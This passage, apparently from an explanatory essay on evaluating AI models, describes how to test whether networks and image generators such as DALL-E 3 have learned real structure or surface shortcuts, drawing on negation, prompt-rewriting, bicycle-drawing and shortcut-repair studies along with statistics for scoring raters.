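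Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested a practical consequence. Their simplest example is the function *y* = |*x*|, which a network can represent with one slope for both sides:

*y* = *k* × [ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)]

The researchers trained networks towards a new slope using only positive values of *x*, then back to the original slope, and repeated this many times. They measured forgetting by how much the networks' answers for negative values got worse. Networks built around a shared slope forgot much less than networks trained from scratch, and Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage on pictures. The advantage held only when the new data suited the existing structure. If the new slope was too different from the old one, the shared structure could break.

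This test measures entanglement better than fracture. If a network has a completely separate slope for each side, training on positive values would leave the negative side untouched, so the network would forget nothing even though it represents one regularity twice. To detect the fracture, the tester should check the negative side before training the network back to the original slope. Training on positive values would have changed both sides of a unified network but only the positive side of a fractured one.

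### One representation of number, or several?

Numbers are a good place to look for fracture in language models, because the same arithmetic should apply whether a problem is about pencils or chickens. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) found that language models represent numbers in separate subspaces (sets of directions in the activations) for different tasks. But the relations between the numbers stayed stable across tasks, and a linear mapping could largely convert one task's representation into another's.

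Under a strict definition, keeping separate versions for separate tasks is a fracture. But these versions have a common structure, which distinguishes them from unrelated pieces of memorised arithmetic. The mapping is weaker evidence that the model itself connects them, because the researchers fitted it from outside the model, and any two representations that put numbers in order will have something in common.

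*Beyond the Readout* (2026) adds interventions, using a multimodal model that does arithmetic from both text and images. One question was whether the change in activations that turns an answer of 52 into 71 has the same effect in both. Copying the change directly from one to the other failed. It worked much better after a rotation and a change of scale:

change for images ≈ *α* × *Q* × (change for text)

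Here *Q* is the rotation and *α* is the scale. With this correction, the intervention controlled the answer 91.4% of the time when the operation was the same. Such rotations worked for all twelve pairings of conditions and could be combined without refitting, so it is unlikely that each one only fitted chance patterns in its own data.

The model therefore arranges numbers in much the same way for text and images, but in different coordinates. As with the linear mappings, the researchers supplied the rotation, so it is unclear whether the network can convert between the coordinates itself. A tester could fine-tune the model on an unfamiliar operation using text alone, then test it on the same operation with numbers in images. If the model had learned the operation only for text, the similar arrangement would have done little to help it apply the operation to images.

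## Deciding what a failure or a pass shows

Someone asks an image generator for a bicycle without wheels and gets one with wheels. The generator may not have learned the connection between wheels and rolling, it may process the word "without" poorly, or another model may have rewritten the request before the drawing began. The same product might point out the mistake if someone showed it the picture. The three explanations predict different results for slightly different requests, so a tester can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time.

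### Trouble with "no"

Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024), in *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, tested DALL-E 3 on three kinds of short logical prompt. The prompts described a physical relation, such as a potato under a spoon, asked for something that was not a potato, or asked for a specific number of potatoes from one to six. The researchers generated 18 pictures for each prompt and showed them in a grid to human raters (178 across all the experiments), who clicked on every picture that matched the prompt.

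| Prompt | Average share of raters who accepted a picture |
|---|---|
| Physical relation | 45% |
| "Not a potato", as written | 12.3% |
| "Not a potato", after GPT-4 rewrote the prompt | 40.7% |
| One object | about 75% |
| Six objects | about 9% |

None of the three kinds reliably scored above 50%, though some easy requests did, such as one object near another (68.1%). Scores for numbers dropped sharply at four objects and stayed low.

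DALL-E 3 could usually draw one potato, spoon or snail, so its failure to leave one out doesn't show that it lacked the concept. Naming the unwanted object nearly always put that object in the picture. A bicycle drawn with wheels after a request for none may therefore reveal trouble with "no" and nothing about wheels. Two extra prompts can check this, as these invented results show:

| Constructed example, share of pictures that are right | Trouble with "no" | Habit of drawing wheels |
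|---|---|---|
| A bicycle without wheels | 10% | 10% |
| A bicycle without a saddle | 12% | 70% |
| A bare bicycle frame hanging on a hook | 80% | 15% |

In the middle column, the model succeeds when the prompt describes the same kind of picture without a negative. In the right-hand column, it can leave out a saddle but still puts wheels on a bare frame. That would be good evidence that the model has learned a surface regularity, although it might still represent what wheels are for.

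Conwell and colleagues suspected that when DALL-E 3 was asked to show two objects in a particular relation, it fell back on their more familiar arrangement. They compared its scores with how often parts of each prompt occur in books and found a rank correlation of 0.43, which fits the suspicion but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Asking for both a spoon under a potato and a potato under a spoon would test the suspicion directly.

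### When another model rewrites the request

In ChatGPT, GPT-4 expanded each request before DALL-E 3 received it. Conwell and colleagues turned this off for most of their tests by adding a sentence that OpenAI suggests for this. When they left it on for the negation prompts, the score rose by 28 points because of GPT-4's rewriting. GPT-4 replaced "not a potato" with another object in about 13% of the prompts, kept the potato and added alternatives in 71%, and changed little in 16%. If every replacement worked and the barely changed prompts did no better than before, the prompts with added alternatives worked only about 36% of the time.

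Prompt rewriting can also hide what an image generator is able to draw. In *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025) generated 100 pictures for each of 48 prompts about dairy and pig farms. With rewriting on, every picture for "A dairy farm" showed cows on pasture, as did 94% when the prompt asked for an accurate picture of what most dairy farms look like. With rewriting blocked, 60% of the pictures for "A dairy farm" showed cows indoors, and 96% of those for "A pig farm" showed pigs indoors.

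The difference was largest for American dairy farms. Pasture appeared in at least 90% of the pictures with rewriting on, but in 4% of those for "A dairy farm in the United States" with rewriting blocked. (The 94% figure comes from a different prompt that named no country, so it isn't the right comparison for the 4%.) The researchers also tried two other countries:

| Dairy farms, rewriting blocked | Pasture, plain prompt | Pasture, "typical" farm | Real access to pasture |
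|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 10% | Under 3% of lactating cows |
| Germany | 6% | 15% | A projected 5% by 2025 |
| New Zealand | 29% | 57% | 99% |

Sheng and colleagues conclude that DALL-E 3 had learned about modern farming and that the rewriting hid this. The pictures show that it could draw indoor farms, but they are weaker evidence that it had learned where such farms are common, because a generator that drew every dairy farm indoors would look almost perfect on the American and German prompts. On New Zealand, the conflict case, DALL-E 3 was far off without rewriting and much closer with it. It did put the three countries in the right order, so the country's name had some effect.

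The instruction to block rewriting didn't always work. When the prompt asked for an accurate picture of most dairy farms, GPT-4 rewrote it anyway, and 77% of the pictures still showed pasture. The researchers detected the rewriting by recording the prompts that DALL-E 3 received. A tester who can't see the final prompt should draw conclusions only about the whole product.

These results may not apply to ChatGPT today. According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes*, OpenAI has replaced DALL-E 3 as the default and launched ChatGPT Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026.

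### Right in words, wrong in the picture

A product can also give the right answer in text and then get it wrong in an image. In *Have we unified image generation and understanding yet?*, Li, Zhang and Cui (2025) told GPT-4o to add three to every number they mentioned. It agreed and replied that 2 now meant 5, but when they asked for two dolphins, it drew two instead of five. The rule may not have carried over from the conversation to the drawing. They give only a handful of such examples, so these don't establish a failure rate.

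Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, measured the difference with 646 questions that a model can answer either in text or with a picture, for example by naming a person or drawing him. The table adds a calculation of the share of questions a model would get right in both forms if success in one were unrelated to success in the other.

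| Model and type of question | Right in text | Right as a picture | Right in both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1, world knowledge | 95.9% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 65.2% |
| GPT-Image-1, reasoning | 73.0% | 56.1% | 51.0% | 40.9% |
| Bagel, world knowledge | 88.2% | 58.5% | 52.2% | 51.6% |
| Bagel, following instructions | 59.2% | 75.7% | 46.4% | 44.8% |

For Bagel, an open model, a right answer in words hardly predicted a right picture for the same question. On instructions, it did better with pictures than with words, so words are not always the stronger form. GPT-Image-1's abilities to answer in words and in pictures overlapped more on reasoning, perhaps only because some questions were easy in both forms. However, the examples from OpenAI's systems pair text from GPT-5-mini with pictures from GPT-Image-1, so the gap may reflect a difference between two models.

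Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned some models on new or corrected facts, presented as either text or pictures. This often had little effect on how the models handled those facts in the other form, which is better evidence that the two abilities draw on separate knowledge.

*GIR-Bench* (2025) found that models could draw something the prompt named, such as New York's Charging Bull sculpture, but failed when they had to work out what to draw from an indirect description. It attributes this partly to the narrow connection between the language model and the component that draws. *What Generation Knows* (2026) describes gaps between understanding and generation as persistent.

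A model that can name the right answer may still fail to recognise a bad drawing, so recognition needs a separate test. A tester could show the model drawings of two bicycles, one rideable and one not, and ask which would work. The order should vary, and the faulty bicycle should look as polished as the other. If the model chooses correctly but can't draw a working bicycle, the product has the information somewhere but isn't using it to draw.

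### What people draw

People often fail this kind of test too. In *The science of cycology* (2006), the psychologist Rebecca Lawson gave people an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. They then tried to pick the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures. Lawson counted only errors that would seriously impair the bicycle, such as a chain around both wheels.

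| Participants | At least one error, drawing | At least one error, choosing |
|---|---|---|
| 81 non-experts | 44% | 40% |
| 94 non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 60% | 55% |
| 68 cycling experts | 9% | 13% |
| 58 non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 16% | 12% |

Poor drawing skills can't explain most of the errors, because people made nearly as many when choosing between finished pictures. Telling them to think about function didn't help either. (The higher error rate in that group was largely due to its higher proportion of women, who made more errors than men in this study.)

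A misplaced chain in a generated picture of a bicycle is poor evidence that the generator lacks knowledge everyone has. Nearly all the people who seldom or never cycled had once learned to ride, and many presumably knew what pedals were for without remembering where the chain went. A tester should give people the same task before claiming that a generator draws bicycles worse than they do.

The study is only a limited excuse for a generator's mistakes. Lawson concluded that people's understanding of bicycles is shallow, so a generator that makes the same mistakes has matched a shallow understanding. The experts' results show that the task is manageable, and experts are the fairer standard for a product that makes technical diagrams. The study is also no excuse for errors that people didn't make, such as ignoring an instruction to leave something out.

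The comparison between people and the generator also depends on what each is shown. Having a bicycle in view reduced people's drawing errors from 44% to 16%. A tester could likewise give the generator a reference photograph and ask for the same bicycle from the other side.

### Passing on familiar items

If the test items were in the training data, a model may pass by reproducing an answer it has already seen. This is a particular risk with published prompts, such as the 17 that Davis reused. The tester should write fresh items that require the same rule, keep them private, and calculate:

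familiarity gap = success on published items − success on fresh items

Suppose a model passes 36 of 40 published items (90%) and 24 of 40 fresh ones (60%). The gap is 30 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 48. The fresh items may simply be harder, so the tester should also test a model trained before the published items came out on both sets. If that model has a similar gap, familiarity with the published items isn't the cause.

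Variants of one item can show whether the model has learned more than a single picture. A child's tricycle, for example, often has its pedals fixed to the front wheel and needs no chain. A model that has learned only what bicycles usually look like may add a chain, while a model that connects pedals with the wheel they drive should leave it out. Similarly, a tandem needs two sets of pedals, and a hand-powered cycle needs cranks within reach of the rider's hands. The tester should report the result for each variant, because an average over ten good bicycles and ten bad tricycles would not show that all the failures were tricycles.

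When a model has been trained to fix a known failure, passing the test afterwards may not show that it has learned the general rule. BERT scored perfectly on HANS after training on similar sentences, but its failures on passives showed that the score was partly due to new surface patterns. Similarly, a company that trains its image generator on pictures of labelled bicycles may fix its bicycles but not its sewing machines. The improvement would be useful, but it would be little evidence that the model understands mechanisms in general.

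### When a language model plans the drawing

The structure of a correct picture may also come from a separate planner. Conwell and colleagues tested a system in which GPT-4 first turned the prompt into a layout of labelled boxes, and a version of Stable Diffusion then filled them in. The system scored 29.4% on the relation prompts, compared with 45% for DALL-E 3. The two systems use different image generators, so planning may not have caused the lower score, but one of the plans was clearly inadequate. For a blanket covering a potato, GPT-4 put a small potato box inside a large blanket box, and nothing in that layout hides the potato. The system scored 14.3% on "covering", while DALL-E 3 scored 54%.

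When such a system succeeds, the tester should score the plan and the picture separately. Giving the generator a deliberately wrong plan, such as one with both pedals pointing down, also helps. If the generator draws that plan faithfully, the correct positions in the earlier picture probably came from the planner.

### Repairs that uncover another shortcut

Removing one shortcut can change how a model responds to another. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. They added a similar watermark to the test pictures to see whether models used it. The table compares a standard ResNet-50 with one trained on repainted images to reduce its reliance on texture.

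| Model | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Change with watermark, all classes | Change with watermark, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points |
| Trained on repainted images | 60.1% | −17.3 points | +52 points |

The watermark improved carton recognition more in the repaired model than in the original, which suggests that the repair strengthened this shortcut. But the repaired model's accuracy over all classes fell less, and the 12-point difference for cartons amounts to only six pictures, because ImageNet has just 50 test pictures of cartons. The safest conclusion is that the repair left a strong watermark shortcut in place and may have strengthened it for cartons.

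Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how a repair can make some results worse even if the model doesn't rely more on the remaining shortcut. In a simplified linear model, the answer depends on a sum:

support for the right answer = intended feature + cues that agree − cues that disagree

Suppose the intended feature has a weight of 2, the background 3 and a watermark 2. A positive total gives the right answer.

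| Constructed example | Before the repair | After removing reliance on the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Only the background misleads | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, right | 2 − 3 = −1, wrong |
| Only the watermark misleads | 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, right | 2 + 3 = 5, right |
| Both mislead | 2 − 3 − 2 = −3, wrong | 2 − 3 = −1, wrong |

The background's weight is 3 throughout. The watermark had been cancelling some of the background's influence, so the model gets the first group wrong after the repair. Alavi proves that in this linear model, removing a shortcut can't lower accuracy on the worst group, though it can lower accuracy on other groups. Deep networks showed the same pattern on artificial and real images. In simulations that edited half of the training examples, however, only 35% of the predicted losses appeared.

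After any repair, the tester should therefore rerun the old conflict tests, including cases where several cues mislead at once. Such cases are rare in ordinary data. In UrbanCars, another dataset that Li and colleagues built, the background and a nearby object each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures, and neither matches in only one picture in 400.

Passing all these tests rules out only the known shortcuts, as the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out.

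### Who scores the pictures

Blind scoring by at least two people, as recommended for the anatomy pictures, is the starting point, but averaging their scores can hide disagreement. A score like DALL-E 3's 45% for relations could mean that all the raters accepted the same 45% of the pictures, or that they disagreed about every picture.

Raw agreement can mislead too, since two raters who pass almost everything will usually agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

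*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each pass 90 of 100 pictures and agree on 84. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so *κ* is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. The raters hardly agree on which pictures are bad. The tester should clarify the scoring rules and have the pictures scored again before comparing any models.

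A model used as a judge needs the same check. GPT-5-mini, which judged the answers to Wang and colleagues' questions, agreed with people on 92% of 200 samples. As with the anatomy judge, high agreement means little when nearly every picture is wrong. On the counting questions, most models got fewer than 10% of their pictures right. The tester should therefore report agreement separately for the pictures people passed and the pictures they failed.

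A judge may also share the generator's shortcut. A vision-language model that relies on having learned that dogs have four legs could approve a picture of a dog with five. The livestock study appears to contain a real case. GPT-4o labelled the pictures as indoor or outdoor scenes, and one of the researchers checked them all and corrected about 230 (4.8%). In 41.7% of those corrections, GPT-4o had labelled animals in outdoor metal pens as indoors, apparently because it treated metal pens as a sign of an indoor scene. The check caught these errors, but the researcher could see GPT-4o's labels, and nobody scored the pictures independently.

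If there are too many pictures to check by hand, testers can audit a random sample of those the judge passed. If they find no errors in 60 pictures, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the passes are wrong. They should audit each type of picture separately, since a shared shortcut will probably affect some types far more than others. They also need to check a sample of failures, because a strict judge can reject good pictures.

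### How strong a claim the evidence permits

| Evidence | Strongest reasonable claim |
|---|---|
| A few selected pictures | The system can produce this error, or can get this right |
| Repeated failures on one prompt | The system usually fails this request, for an unknown reason |
| Failures that remain after checks on wording and rewriting | The system has trouble drawing this structure |
| Wrong drawings, but correct choices between good and bad pictures | The product has relevant information that doesn't reach the drawing |
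| A high score on published or ordinary items | The system does well on items like these |
| A pass on fresh conflict cases | The named shortcut doesn't explain the result |
| A pass on fresh variants, with the old tests rerun after any repair | The system follows the intended rule within the range tested |
| A successful probe that also passes a control task | The network contains the information |
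| A targeted change to the activations that changes the output as predicted | The network uses the information |
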